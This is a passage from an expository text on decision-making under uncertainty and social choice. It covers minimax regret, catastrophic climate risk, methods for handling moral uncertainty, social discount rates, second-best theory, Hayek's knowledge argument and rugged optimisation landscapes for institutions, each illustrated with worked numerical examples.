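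A planner who uses minimax regret does consider what A could achieve, but her choice can depend on options that she rejects. Suppose a third treatment, C, yields 0 if theory 1 is true and 7 if theory 2 is true. If everyone must get the same treatment, the largest regret is now 7 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C, so she switches from A to B even though nothing about either has changed. The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in the 1950s, and it resembles the worry about spoilers in elections. A defender of the rule could answer that C shows how much the hospital could achieve if theory 2 is true, which makes choosing A look like a bigger mistake. But a regulator who banned C would make the hospital go back to A.

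Neither maximin nor minimax regret depends on how likely each theory is. If theory 1 had only a one-in-a-million chance of being true, a planner who minimised her largest regret would still choose A, which would almost certainly do nothing. She would be foolish to ignore that information. Even without an exact figure, knowing that the chance is below 0.3, for example, is enough to show that B has the higher expected utility. The two rules make most sense when she has no such knowledge, and even then she has to decide which theories are credible enough to list.

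Manski admits that a planner who uses any of these rules can call her choice reasonable but not optimal, and that decision theory can't help with possibilities nobody has thought of. But he has a good case against the method that medical researchers commonly use instead. They recommend a new treatment only if it passes a test that limits the chance of wrongly adopting it to 5 per cent, but they accept a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it. Nobody has shown why these figures are right for patients, and the test doesn't account for how much harm each mistake would do, whereas regret combines the chance of a mistake with its size.

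### Small chances of catastrophe

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that even a planner who has probabilities may be unable to finish her calculation. He asked how much people should give up now to provide a little more for a future that climate change might ruin. The poorer people are in that future, the more an extra unit of consumption is worth to them. Economists often assume that it is worth four times as much to someone with half of today's consumption, sixteen times as much to someone with a quarter, and so on.

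Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that consumption falls to half, and that each further halving is a tenth as likely as the last. To find how much these disasters add to the value of the extra unit, we multiply each probability by what the unit would be worth, which quadruples with each halving, and add the results. The first three terms are 0.04, 0.016 and 0.0064, and the whole series adds up to less than 0.07. If each halving is instead a third as likely as the last, the terms become 0.04, 0.053, 0.071 and so on, growing for ever, so the sum has no limit even though the chance that any of the disasters happens is only 1.5 per cent.

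Economists call a distribution fat-tailed if probabilities fall only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Weitzman thought the distribution of possible warming was fat-tailed because we have to estimate its range from limited evidence, and not knowing the range makes extreme warming more likely than if we knew it. In his model, the expected value of the extra unit was infinite, a result economists call the dismal theorem. An analyst can get a finite answer by ignoring disasters beyond a certain size, but the answer then depends on the cutoff. In the example, the answer is 0.39 if she stops after five halvings, 2 after ten, and almost 38 after twenty.

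William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions. In the usual formula, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. This implies that society should pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, which nobody does to prevent asteroid strikes. The formula also makes little sense at such extremes, because economists have no evidence about how people would value anything if they had to live on a thousandth of what they consume today.

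Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, pointed out that once we limit how much an extra unit of consumption can be worth, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending on the climate as a fat-tailed one. Whether it does depends on how likely the moderately bad outcomes are and how high the limit is. He also noted that climate change competes with other possible catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear terrorism. If each one gave society a reason to spend without limit, society would have no way to divide its money among them.

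John Horowitz and Andreas Lange argued that an infinite value for the first unit doesn't mean that we should give up everything. Suppose we could store a tenth of today's consumption so safely that it would survive any disaster. Future people would then never have less than that, so an extra unit could be worth at most 100 times what it is worth today. With a 1.5 per cent chance of disaster, the sum could not exceed 1.5. This answers the claim about infinite spending only if a society can protect some consumption from the worst outcomes.

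Weitzman thought that economists should be much less confident in cost–benefit analyses that leave out extreme outcomes or depend on an unstated assumption about them, but he did not conclude that society should spend everything on the climate. He also doubted that governments could wait and correct course later, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long.

He proposed to make the sum finite by setting a limit that works like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. Economists can estimate the value of a statistical life from workers' pay, but there is no market price for the end of civilisation. People who count everyone who would otherwise have been born will set the limit far higher than people who count only those alive at the time, and better climate models won't settle which of them is right.

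## When people are unsure, or disagree, about what is good

A climate planner may be unsure whether to count people who may never be born. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which moral view is correct rather than about the facts. A member of the town council could face the same kind of uncertainty when choosing between P, Q and R. She accepts every figure in the table and thinks the utilitarian sum is probably the right way to combine them, but she also takes the square-root rule and maximin seriously.

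MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, advise her to treat these theories as she would treat possible states of the world. She gives each theory a probability that reflects how far she believes it. She then asks how strong her reasons for choosing each policy would be if that theory were true, which they call the policy's choiceworthiness. She picks the policy with the highest average:

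expected choiceworthiness of x = p₁C₁(x) + p₂C₂(x) + … + pₙCₙ(x),

where pᵢ is the probability of theory i and Cᵢ(x) is the choiceworthiness of x if that theory is true.

### Why treat moral doubt like factual doubt?

MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she shouldn't eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which experiences make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt required different decision rules, she would have to find out which kind she had before deciding, and the answer could change what she should do, which seems bizarre.

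One objection to assigning probabilities to moral theories is that a theory is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so its probability can't be anything between 0 and 1. A reply is that the 1,000th digit of π is also fixed, yet someone who hasn't worked it out can sensibly pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the digit is 7.

Averaging also lets people hedge. Susan has medicine that could help a human or a chimpanzee, and she thinks the chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to matter a great deal or not at all. If she gives all the medicine to one of them, she has an even chance of doing something extremely wrong. Splitting it is slightly wrong whichever view is true, but it looks like the sensible choice.

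### Three theories and three scales

Suppose the councillor gives the sum a probability of 50 per cent, the square-root rule 30 per cent and maximin 20 per cent. To put the theories on one scale, she gives the worst policy under each theory a score of 0 and the best a score of 1.

| Theory | Policy P | Policy Q | Policy R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (50%) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Square roots (30%) | 0 | 1 | 0.14 |
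| Maximin (20%) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.24 |

Q wins, although the likeliest theory favours P, because Q is halfway up the scale by the two theories that don't put it first.

But this result depends on the scale the councillor chose. If she uses the original totals instead, such as 20 for P by the sum and 7.33 by square roots, P wins with 12.60 against 12.54 for Q and 12.41 for R. Average well-being would represent utilitarianism just as well as the total, since it ranks the policies the same way and keeps the gaps between them in proportion. If she therefore divides the utilitarian totals by three and leaves the other figures alone, R wins with 6.41, against 6.21 for Q and 5.93 for P. Each policy can come first, depending on the scale, even though she hasn't changed her mind about any theory.

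A moral theory may imply that one difference in value is twice as large as another, but not how large either is by the standard of a rival theory. Economists met the same problem when they tried to add up different people's utilities.

MacAskill and colleagues show that a life cannot serve as a common unit for comparing utilitarian and prioritarian value, even though both views hold that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty, both 16, nine more years each. Saving either one is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to a utilitarian who counts years, and √25 − √16 = 1 to a prioritarian who counts the square root of years lived. If both are 64, the utilitarian value is still 9, but the prioritarian value is √73 − √64, or about 0.54. Treating a life as worth the same on both views would therefore make one prioritarian unit equal 9 utilitarian units in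 the first case and about 16.5 in the second.

### Giving each theory an equal say

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed scoring each moral theory's worst option 0 and its best 1, to treat the theories fairly. Amartya Sen had already objected to the same rule for people, because other rules treat everybody just as evenly. For example, we could score each person's worst option 0 and make that person's scores add up to 1.

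MacAskill and colleagues also think that Lockhart's rule gives some theories too much influence. They imagine that Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion people living in agony, and 1 per cent confident that lying is always absolutely wrong. Lockhart's rule gives the worst act under each theory the same score, so lying counts as being as bad under the second theory as the agony is under the first. By this rule, Sophie shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family.

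They recommend giving each theory's scores the same variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If a theory gives every option either the top or the bottom score on its scale, its scores have a large variance for their range, so this method shrinks them. Geometrically, the method places each theory at the same distance from a theory that ranks all options equally and so has no influence. They use it only when theories share no real unit, and they argue that theories often do share one.

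With the council's figures, equal variances give Q a score of 0.42, P 0.11 and R −0.53, so Q again scores highest. But the two methods can disagree. A councillor who gave the sum 66 per cent and square roots 34 per cent would choose Q on the scale from 0 to 1, but P with equal variances.

The results of both methods also depend on which options are listed. Suppose somebody adds policy S, which would leave the well-off at 14, the middling at 5 and the poor at 0. None of the three theories ranks S first, but it scores so badly on the square-root theory that the gap between P and Q almost disappears on that theory's scale. With the councillor's original probabilities, P now wins by 0.84 to 0.68 on the scale from 0 to 1, and it also wins when the theories are given equal variances.

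She could avoid this by fixing each theory's scale across every conceivable option, but nobody knows how a tax cut would rank among them. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept that the result depends on which options are listed, and note that theories, unlike voters, can't misreport their rankings. But an official who wants P could still add S to the list on purpose, as under Borda's method.

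### Theories with extreme stakes

If theories do share a unit, an unlikely theory can dominate the decision. Suppose the councillor gives a 1 per cent probability to the view that taking anything from people who earned it is a wrong 1,000 times as large as the gap between the best and worst policies under any other theory. Q and R each lose 10 points on average, so P has the highest average score whatever she thinks of the other theories.

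If a theory makes some act infinitely wrong, even a tiny probability that the theory is true makes the act's average infinitely bad. The councillor must then also allow some probability that neglecting the poor is infinitely wrong, so the averages can no longer be used to rank the options. MacAskill and colleagues reply that factual uncertainty creates the same difficulty, since there is some chance that only churchgoers enter an infinitely good heaven. They expect one solution to work for both kinds of uncertainty, but admit that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory one.

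### Following the likeliest theory

The councillor could avoid these comparisons by acting on the theory she finds most probable and choosing P. Philosophers call this rule My Favourite Theory. One objection is that her favourite depends on how she counts theories. Suppose someone is 98 per cent confident that the worse off should have priority, but divides that confidence equally among 98 slightly different formulas and gives the remaining 2 per cent to utilitarianism. Utilitarianism is then their favourite theory, and under the rule they must do what it recommends even when that act is wrong according to all 98 formulas.

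The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who had defended the rule in 2014, found a more serious fault in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022). His example is someone evenly split between two theories who knows that a new argument will soon move her to 60–40, but not which theory it will favour. She will then choose between a safe policy, worth 4 by both theories, and a bold one, worth 5 by the theory she has come to favour and 1 by the other.

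Her rule will make her choose the bold policy either way. But whichever theory is true, there is only a 60 per cent chance that the argument will have pointed to it. By that theory's standard, her plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average, while always choosing the safe policy is worth 4. Both theories therefore rank her plan below always choosing the safe policy. Gustafsson argues that Borda's method and equal variances have the same problem, so avoiding comparisons between theories has a drawback.

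### Bargains and parliaments

Another approach is to look for a compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine that a representative of each theory bargains with the others, and apply John Nash's formula. The best deal has the highest value of

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ,

where uᵢ is the deal's score by theory i, dᵢ is the score if the talks fail, and pᵢ is the theory's probability. As before, rescaling one set of scores leaves the order of the products unchanged, so a theory can't gain influence just by using large numbers.

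The councillor still has to decide what happens if the talks fail. If each representative would then get her worst outcome, Q wins, because it is the only policy that none of the three theories ranks last. If instead a lottery would pick P, Q or R with chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the utilitarian representative can expect a total of 19.3, so she refuses Q, which offers 19. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no uniquely convincing choice of what should happen if the talks fail.

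The result also depends on how many decisions go into one negotiation. In their example, Jenny has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend a million dollars on preventing human extinction or on helping homeless people. She is evenly split between utilitarianism, under which the choice about money matters far more, and common-sense morality, under which the choice about killing matters far more. If she treats the choices separately, she tosses a coin for each, and her expected score is 0 under both theories, on scales from −10 to 10. If she treats them together, she lets the two die and funds the work on extinction, which scores 9 under both. To get the right answer every time, she would have to settle all her decisions at once.

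In a 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a form of expected choiceworthiness to bargaining. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, calls the choice between the two an open question.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the way many donors already behave. They give each theory's representative a share of the money equal to that theory's probability and let the representatives trade. Suppose Jane is evenly split between a view on which more births are good and one on which they are bad. Without a trade, half her money would go to fertility treatment and half to contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both representatives would rather fund bed nets against malaria, so they agree to do that. This works well for money that the council can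 divide, but less well for a choice between whole policies such as P, Q and R. Kaczmarek and colleagues also say that the main challenge for bargaining is how to group decisions.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which gives even a large majority a reason to compromise. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. The main objection is that Condorcet's cycle occurs again if three equally likely theories rank the options as Ann, Bob and Carol did.

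The council could also read the 50, 30 and 20 per cent as the shares of residents who hold each view. The arithmetic would be the same, but residents, unlike theories, have interests and can complain of unfair treatment. *Moral uncertainty and public justification* connects the two situations by arguing that our own uncertainty gives us some reason to want institutions that we can justify to everyone, though other reasons can outweigh it.

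### Discounting the future

Governments face a dispute of this kind whenever they weigh present costs against distant benefits. The social discount rate is the rate at which they reduce the value of a future pound. Economists usually analyse it with a formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey's work of 1928:

r = δ + ηg.

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η is the same parameter as ε in the income weights. δ is the rate at which society discounts well-being merely because it comes later, a practice Ramsey called "ethically indefensible".

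In his 2006 climate report, Stern set δ at 0.1 per cent, to allow for the chance that humanity won't survive. With η at 1 and growth at 1.3 per cent, his rate was 1.4 per cent. William Nordhaus used roughly 1.5 per cent for δ, 2 for η and 2 per cent for growth, which gives 5.5 per cent. Preventing a million pounds of damage a hundred years from now is worth about £249,000 today at Stern's rate and about £4,700 at Nordhaus's. This difference largely explains why Stern called for immediate, drastic cuts in emissions and Nordhaus for a gradual start.

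Nordhaus chose his figures to match the returns that people earn on investments. If a government can earn 5.5 per cent elsewhere, he argued, it could leave future people richer by investing there than by cutting emissions for a smaller return. That holds only if somebody sets the money aside for them, which is the same problem that Kaldor's hypothetical compensation faces. Market returns also reflect how people now alive weigh their own spending now against their own spending later, not the preferences of people who will be born in 2150.

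Stern's figures also have awkward consequences. The economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that in a simple model with a 4 per cent return on capital, they imply that people today should save 97.5 per cent of their income. If η is 2, the share falls to about 49 per cent. A small δ is easier to defend alongside a larger η, but a larger η raises the discount rate again.

### What the experts recommend

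In 2018 Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje published a survey of about 200 economists who had written on discounting. Their recommended long-term rates ran from 0 to 10 per cent, with an average of 2.27 and a median of 2. A million pounds in a hundred years is worth a million pounds now at the lowest of these rates and £73 at the highest. The most common answer for δ was zero, but the average was 1.1 per cent. Even so, more than three-quarters of the experts found a rate of 2 per cent acceptable, and 92 per cent would accept some rate between 1 and 3 per cent.

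The same team later surveyed philosophers and reported in 2023 that philosophers' and economists' answers imply similar climate policies, though for different reasons. That agreement is enough for a government that needs a discount rate now. But people who support 2 per cent for different reasons may disagree again when the growth forecast changes.

Suppose a government planner thinks discount rates of 1 per cent and 5 per cent are equally likely to be right. She could average them to get 3 per cent, but in 1998 Martin Weitzman argued for averaging the present values instead. A pound in a hundred years is worth 37p today at 1 per cent and 0.8p at 5 per cent. The average, 19p, corresponds to a rate of 1.7 per cent. Over 300 years the equivalent rate falls to 1.2 per cent, because benefits that distant are worth almost nothing at 5 per cent, so nearly all of the average comes from the 1 per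 cent rate.

Christian Gollier then showed that the answer reverses if she measures value in future pounds. A pound invested today grows to £2.70 in a century at 1 per cent and to £131.50 at 5 per cent. The average, £67, corresponds to a rate of 4.3 per cent. As with P, Q and R, the result depends on the point at which the two views share a unit.

In 2010 Gollier and Weitzman agreed that the discount rate should fall over time towards its lowest possible value, once we allow for how much people in each case would value an extra pound. This result applies to uncertainty about future returns on investment. It doesn't show how to average Stern's and Nordhaus's moral views, because no fact determines whether they agree about the value of a pound today or about the value of a pound in 2126.

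People can vote without a common unit for comparing their views. Suppose experts disagree about the discount rate, and each has a preferred rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed that the median of their preferred rates then wins a majority vote. American officials chose 2 per cent in 2023, but the circular that the Trump administration restored in 2025 uses 3 and 7 per cent. At 7 per cent, £1 million received in a century is worth about £1,150 today.

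### Economists and the far future

Ramsey's formula, the case for falling discount rates and Weitzman's work on catastrophes all help us think about people who will live centuries from now. But Noy and Noy (2022), in *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics*, judge that academic economists have contributed very little to research on the very long-term future. They think economists' tools for optimising within limits, analysing strategic behaviour and making choices over time suit the subject well.

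Noy and Noy argue that few economists study how growth might develop over the rest of this century because the profession prefers methods that resemble those of physics. Leading journals reward general mathematical theory and precise estimates of cause and effect, which usually need large datasets, and most of those begin in the 1980s or 1990s. Economists get little credit for forecasts, books or work with other disciplines. Noy and Noy also criticise the habit of inferring the social discount rate from financial returns, because it lets economists take present attitudes as given and leave the moral judgement to someone else.

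Their evidence is partly their own impression of the profession, though they also cite a survey in which most economists disliked its current norms. Their explanation fits the discounting literature. Economists have analysed the discounting formula in great detail but have done much less to forecast what the world will be like when the benefits arrive, although the formula's growth rate depends on it.

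## Can the best arrangement be found in a complex society?

Even if the town's residents settled all their moral disputes and agreed on how to measure well-being, how to combine it and how much the future counts, the council would still have to find the policy that scores highest on this complete objective. This is hard because the parts of a town affect one another, so a change that looks like an improvement on its own can leave the whole town worse off.

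### Two faults that cancel out

Suppose a single factory makes all the cement in a region. If it sells Q units, buyers will pay 10 − Q for each. A unit costs 2 to make, and its pollution does 4 of damage to people nearby, for which the factory pays nothing. The last unit therefore adds 10 − Q − 2 − 4 to the region's net benefit, and Q units together add

4Q − Q²/2,

which is highest, at 8, when the factory makes 4 units.

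The factory has no rivals, so it can hold back output to keep its price up. Its profit is (8 − Q)Q, which is also highest at 4 units. The region has two faults, a monopoly and a harm that nobody pays for, and they happen to cancel out.

| | Units made | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no pollution tax | 4 | 8 |
| Competition, no pollution tax | 8 | 0 |
| Monopoly, pollution tax of 4 | 2 | 6 |
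| Competition, pollution tax of 4 | 4 | 8 |

If the government only breaks up the monopoly, competition drives the price down to 2. Buyers then take 8 units, half of which are worth less to them than the 6 that each costs in production and damage. If the government only taxes the pollution, the factory cuts its output to 2 units. Doing both merely returns the region's net benefit to 8, although the treasury now collects the 16 that used to be the factory's profit.

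In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that this problem is general. When an economy is doing as well as it can, certain conditions hold, such as every price being equal to the cost of making one more unit. If something prevents one of these conditions from holding, meeting the others is generally no longer the best policy. Lipsey and Lancaster called the best outcome that is still possible the second best. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, compares this situation to baking a chocolate cake for friends and finding that you forgot the chocolate. You would do better to buy a cake than to follow the rest of the recipe.

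Lancaster's illustration had a competitive industry, a monopoly that nobody could change, and an industry that the government regulated. If the government set the regulated industry's price at cost, people would buy too much from it and too little from the monopoly, so the best price was above cost.

Second-best theory can help with real public questions, although *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an article in the *Cato Journal*, dismisses it as a blackboard exercise. For example, Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2016), in *Market-based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, studied policies to limit greenhouse gases from American cement plants. They found that making the plants pay the full cost of their emissions could reduce welfare, because the plants already had the power to keep prices high and some production would move abroad and pollute there instead. In a 2013 version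 of the paper, they credited the point about market power to James Buchanan, who had made it in 1969.

The theory doesn't imply that governments should leave monopolies alone. In the example, breaking up the monopoly raises net benefit if the damage per unit is below 2 and lowers it if the damage is above 2. An official could often find out whether the damage is above or below 2 without measuring the whole economy.

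Economists disagree about what an official should do when she can't find the best arrangement. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that a government that doesn't know how other faults affect a market should follow the textbook rule there. Lipsey (2017) replied in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* that Ng's proof works only if the economy was at its best to begin with, which no economy is. He thinks officials should do nothing if they have no idea which direction of change would help. Suppose output in the cement example is 6, and an official who doesn't know the best level changes it by 1 in a random direction. Net benefit rises from 6 to 7.5 if output falls and drops to 3.5 if output rises, so on average the change reduces net benefit by 0.5.

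This is a good argument against large blind changes that nobody can reverse. But an official who can try a change, watch the result and undo it will lose at most 2.5 until it is undone, and will then know which way to go. Lipsey doesn't recommend doing nothing in general either. He says that if he had thought governments must find the second best before acting, he would never have given policy advice.

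### Knowledge that nobody holds

The cement example gave the demand, the cost and the damage. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that nobody has figures like these for a whole economy. If one mind did have them, he wrote, finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic. But each person has only a few pieces of the information, and these often contradict one another.

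Much of this information concerns particular places and moments. Hayek's examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers, and an estate agent who knows which opportunities exist this week. A central office can't collect such knowledge as statistics, because producing statistics means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be important.

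Hayek thought that prices largely solve this problem. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and people all over the world use less tin without knowing why. Suppose three workshops each use one tonne, which is worth 9 to the first, 6 to the second and 3 to the third. If only two tonnes are left, the price will rise above 3 and the third workshop will stop buying. A planner would have to ask all three what tin was worth to them, and each would have a reason to exaggerate.

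In a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek went further and argued that some of the facts a planner needs would stay unknown, or at least unused, if people didn't compete. Nobody would hold a race if they already knew who would win. Similarly, nobody knows whether a town wants a bakery that opens at midnight until somebody opens one, and surveying residents is a poor substitute.

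In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek distinguished systems we can understand through averages from systems whose behaviour depends on how the individual parts connect. We can't predict the score of a ball game without knowing the state of every player's heart, lungs and attention at each moment. But if we know the rules, we can predict what kinds of moves the players will make. Hayek thought economists could make only this looser kind of prediction, and that governments should therefore act like gardeners, who provide good conditions for growth, rather than craftsmen, who shape every detail.

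These arguments are strong against a government that wants to direct production in detail, but weaker against the council's choice between P, Q and R. If the council gave money to the poor, each household could spend it using knowledge that the council lacks. Prices can also be misleading. Under competition, cement sells for 2 although each unit does 4 of damage, so people will buy too much. And a price reflects only what people can pay. Hayek admitted that markets don't ensure that people's more important needs come before less important ones.

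Hayek did not think that a market maximises anything for society as a whole. He thought the most we can aim for is to improve the prospects of a person picked at random. This is close to Harsanyi's impartial observer, who doesn't know which member of society she will be. Anyone who accepts Hayek's standard can ask which taxes, schools and hospitals would improve a random person's prospects most. That is again a search for the best arrangement, but it covers only general rules and leaves the details to individuals.

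Hayek also conceded that nobody can test how well competition discovers facts in the cases that matter, because a tester would have to know the facts already. He relied on history, which he thought showed that societies with competition do better. That is evidence for having markets in general, but it doesn't show whether a particular clinic should be private. Ulrich Witt's *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) reappraises Hayek's case. "Ambiguous" is a fair description, because competition leads firms to discover better medicines but also loan terms that customers will misunderstand.

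### Peaks that small steps can't reach

Sam Harris pictures morality as a landscape with many peaks. In a formal version of this picture, a step-by-step search can get stuck at a local optimum, as the council did with its all-buses budget. Suppose a poor country could set up three institutions: a register of who owns which land, courts that enforce loans, and banks that lend against land. Each institution costs money, and none is much use alone. The country's well-being is 5 with none of them, 4 with any one, 6 with any two and 10 with all three.

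A government that adds or removes one institution at a time, and keeps only the changes that help, will stay at 5 because each such change leads down to 4. If it changed two at once, it could go from 5 to 6, and then to 10.

Finding the best arrangement is easy with three institutions, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no institutions can be arranged in 1,048,576 ways. A government that considers changing one institution at a time has 20 options to examine, compared with 190 for changing two at once and 4,845 for changing four at once.

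The biologist Stuart Kauffman devised a model, now widely used in management research as well as biology, in which we can control how rugged a landscape is. An arrangement has N features, each of which is either on or off. The value of the arrangement is

V = f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N,

where the contribution fᵢ of feature i depends on whether that feature is on and on the states of K other features. Kauffman drew the contributions at random, because he was interested in what such landscapes are typically like.

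If K is 0, no feature affects what another contributes, so we can set each feature to whichever state is better and reach the single peak. This takes N/2 steps on average from a random start. If K is 1, there can be two peaks. Suppose a clinic contributes 4 if there is a bus to it and −1 if there isn't, and the bus contributes 1 if there is a clinic and −2 if there isn't. The two peaks are a town with neither, at 0, and a town with both, at 5, because a town with only the clinic is at −1 and a town with only the bus is at −2.

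At the other extreme, K is N − 1 and every feature affects every other. Changing one feature then redraws all the contributions, so knowing an arrangement's value doesn't help predict its neighbours' values. An arrangement is a local optimum if its value is higher than those of its N neighbours. All N + 1 arrangements are equally likely to have the highest value, so the probability of a local optimum is 1/(N + 1), which *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007) lists among the model's basic properties. With twenty features, that is about one arrangement in 21, so there are nearly 50,000 local optima where a search can get stuck.

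Real landscapes are probably less rugged than that. Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017), in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*, report that completely random landscapes are more rugged than the ones biologists have measured. They also show that ruggedness depends on which features interact, as well as how many. Suppose the twenty institutions fall into five groups of four, and each institution affects only those in its own group. A government can then find the best version of each group separately, comparing 16 arrangements in each of five groups, or 80 in all, instead of more than a million. A market designer like Alvin Roth, who improves one market at a time, relies on the rest of society having roughly this structure.

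Nobody knows how well the bet holds for a society's main institutions. In *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*, Gerald Gaus cites fieldwork by Elinor and Vincent Ostrom on how communities govern themselves. They found that rules depend heavily on one another, so changing a single rule can lead to very different outcomes. This is good evidence that rules interact, but it doesn't show how many peaks there are.

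### Do we need to know where the summit is?

Amartya Sen thought that we can judge one policy more just than another without a theory of perfect justice, in the same way that we can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain in the world. He disagreed with the many philosophers who have thought that to improve a society, we should begin by working out what a perfectly just one would be like.

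*The Tyranny of a Metaphor* (Wiens 2017) summarises the philosopher A. John Simmons's reply that people who only ever move to higher ground may get stuck on a minor peak. The country with three possible institutions stays at 5 because it compares only arrangements close to its current one. Sen's method allows it to compare having no institutions, valued at 5, directly with having all three, valued at 10. The government doesn't have to know that 10 is the highest value possible, but it does have to know roughly what life would be like with three institutions it has never had.

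Gaus, an American political philosopher, built his book *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) on this difficulty. If the landscape has a single peak, we can reach the top by climbing, so we don't need a picture of the ideal society. If it is completely rugged, such a picture helps little, because even a small mistake about where we are could put us somewhere far better or far worse. An ideal can guide us only on landscapes between these extremes, and there it often lies in a different direction from the improvements within reach. Gaus calls the dilemma of which to pursue "The Choice".

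Gaus gives an example with four areas of life: public goods, private goods, incomes, and jobs. A society can organise each through a market, a bureaucracy or democratic votes. It starts with a bureaucracy providing public goods and markets handling the rest, and scores 50 for justice. For a certain kind of democratic socialist, the ideal is to keep the market for private goods and decide everything else by vote, which would score 100. If the society first puts public goods to a vote, it moves closer to the ideal, but the rich, whose incomes the market still sets, may come to dominate the votes, and the score falls to 40. If it instead lets officials set incomes, the score rises to 60, but this also creates a powerful class of experts, which Gaus counts as a move away from the ideal.

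If we count only how many areas differ from the ideal, letting officials set incomes doesn't move the society away from it, because three areas differ both before and after the change. Gaus's claim depends on judging that rule by officials is less like democracy than a market is. So people who agree on the ideal can still disagree about which changes bring a society closer to it.

Suppose the society can either stay at a safe 60 or move towards the ideal. Moving means spending one decade at 40, then having a probability p of reaching 100 and otherwise staying at 40. If the society plans for two decades, moving is better only if p is above two-thirds. If it plans for eleven decades, p needs to be above only about 37 per cent. People who care more about the distant future therefore have more reason to gamble on an ideal, if they have good grounds for their estimate of the probability.

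Gaus doubts that we can find the best arrangement for a complex society. He thinks we understand arrangements close to our own fairly well, but have little idea how a very different society would work. If we got nearer to the ideal, we would learn more about it and probably change our minds. He concludes that we should take the improvements we can be sure of, and let people with different ideas explore alternatives. This is sensible advice about redesigning a whole society, but it is less convincing where other societies have already tried the distant arrangement. For example, a country without a land register can learn what to expect from countries that have one.

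### Many people searching

Scott Page, an American social scientist, is more hopeful about the search. With the economist Lu Hong, he showed that people who think about a problem in different ways can escape local optima that would trap each of them alone, because a group gets stuck only where every member is stuck. Suppose one official changes institutions one at a time and stops at 5. Her colleague grew up in a country that introduced land registers, courts and banks in a single reform, so the colleague thinks of them as one package and can get to all three in one step.

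The argument requires the members to recognise a better option when somebody proposes it. If they were looking for the shortest delivery route, they could add up the distances. Nobody can do that for a new constitution. Page's answer is partly that a group's guesses can be better than its members' guesses. For any set of guesses,

(error of the average)² = average of (each person's error)² − average of (each guess's distance from the average guess)².

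Suppose a reform would bring a town to a score of 10, and three officials guess 4, 9 and 11. Their average guess is 8, which has a squared error of 4, while their individual squared errors average 12.67. If they instead guess 4, 5 and 6, their average guess is 5, which has a squared error of 25, barely below the 25.67 average of their individual squared errors. Different views help when people make different mistakes, and people who have all lived in the same society may well make the same mistakes about a very different one.

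Gaus adds that diversity makes judging proposals harder, because the more varied a group is, the more of its proposals will look strange to most of its members. This hardly matters in fields where people can test proposals easily. In politics, it can mean that the best proposal comes from someone nobody else believes.

Hong and Page also assume that everybody values the options in the same way. In the council's town, the well-off, the middling and the poor value them differently. Policy P is best for the well-off and R is best for the poor, so they won't agree on the best policy no matter how many ways of searching they combine. Using diverse methods helps people find what they all want, but it doesn't settle the disagreements about aims discussed in the earlier sections.

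### Who draws the heights?

Wiens makes a similar complaint about the whole debate. He thinks the image of a mountain range leads philosophers to ask how to reach high ground and to forget to ask what makes it high. Gaus simply gives each possible society a score for justice, but John Rawls and Robert Nozick, whose ideals he discusses, spent most of their effort arguing for their standards. Wiens thinks their arguments also have the form of an optimisation problem, comparing possible societies by some principle within limits set by assumptions about what people are like and what is feasible. A different assumption about human motives can give a different ideal, and the scores alone don't show this.

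Gaus replies that he left justification out on purpose. He adds that all models omit something, and that game theory began as an analogy with board games but no longer depends on them. He claims that *if* institutions interact, people will face The Choice, whatever standard they use to score societies. This is a fair defence of his conclusion, but it also means that neither his model nor Harris's landscape can help the council decide whether P or R is higher.

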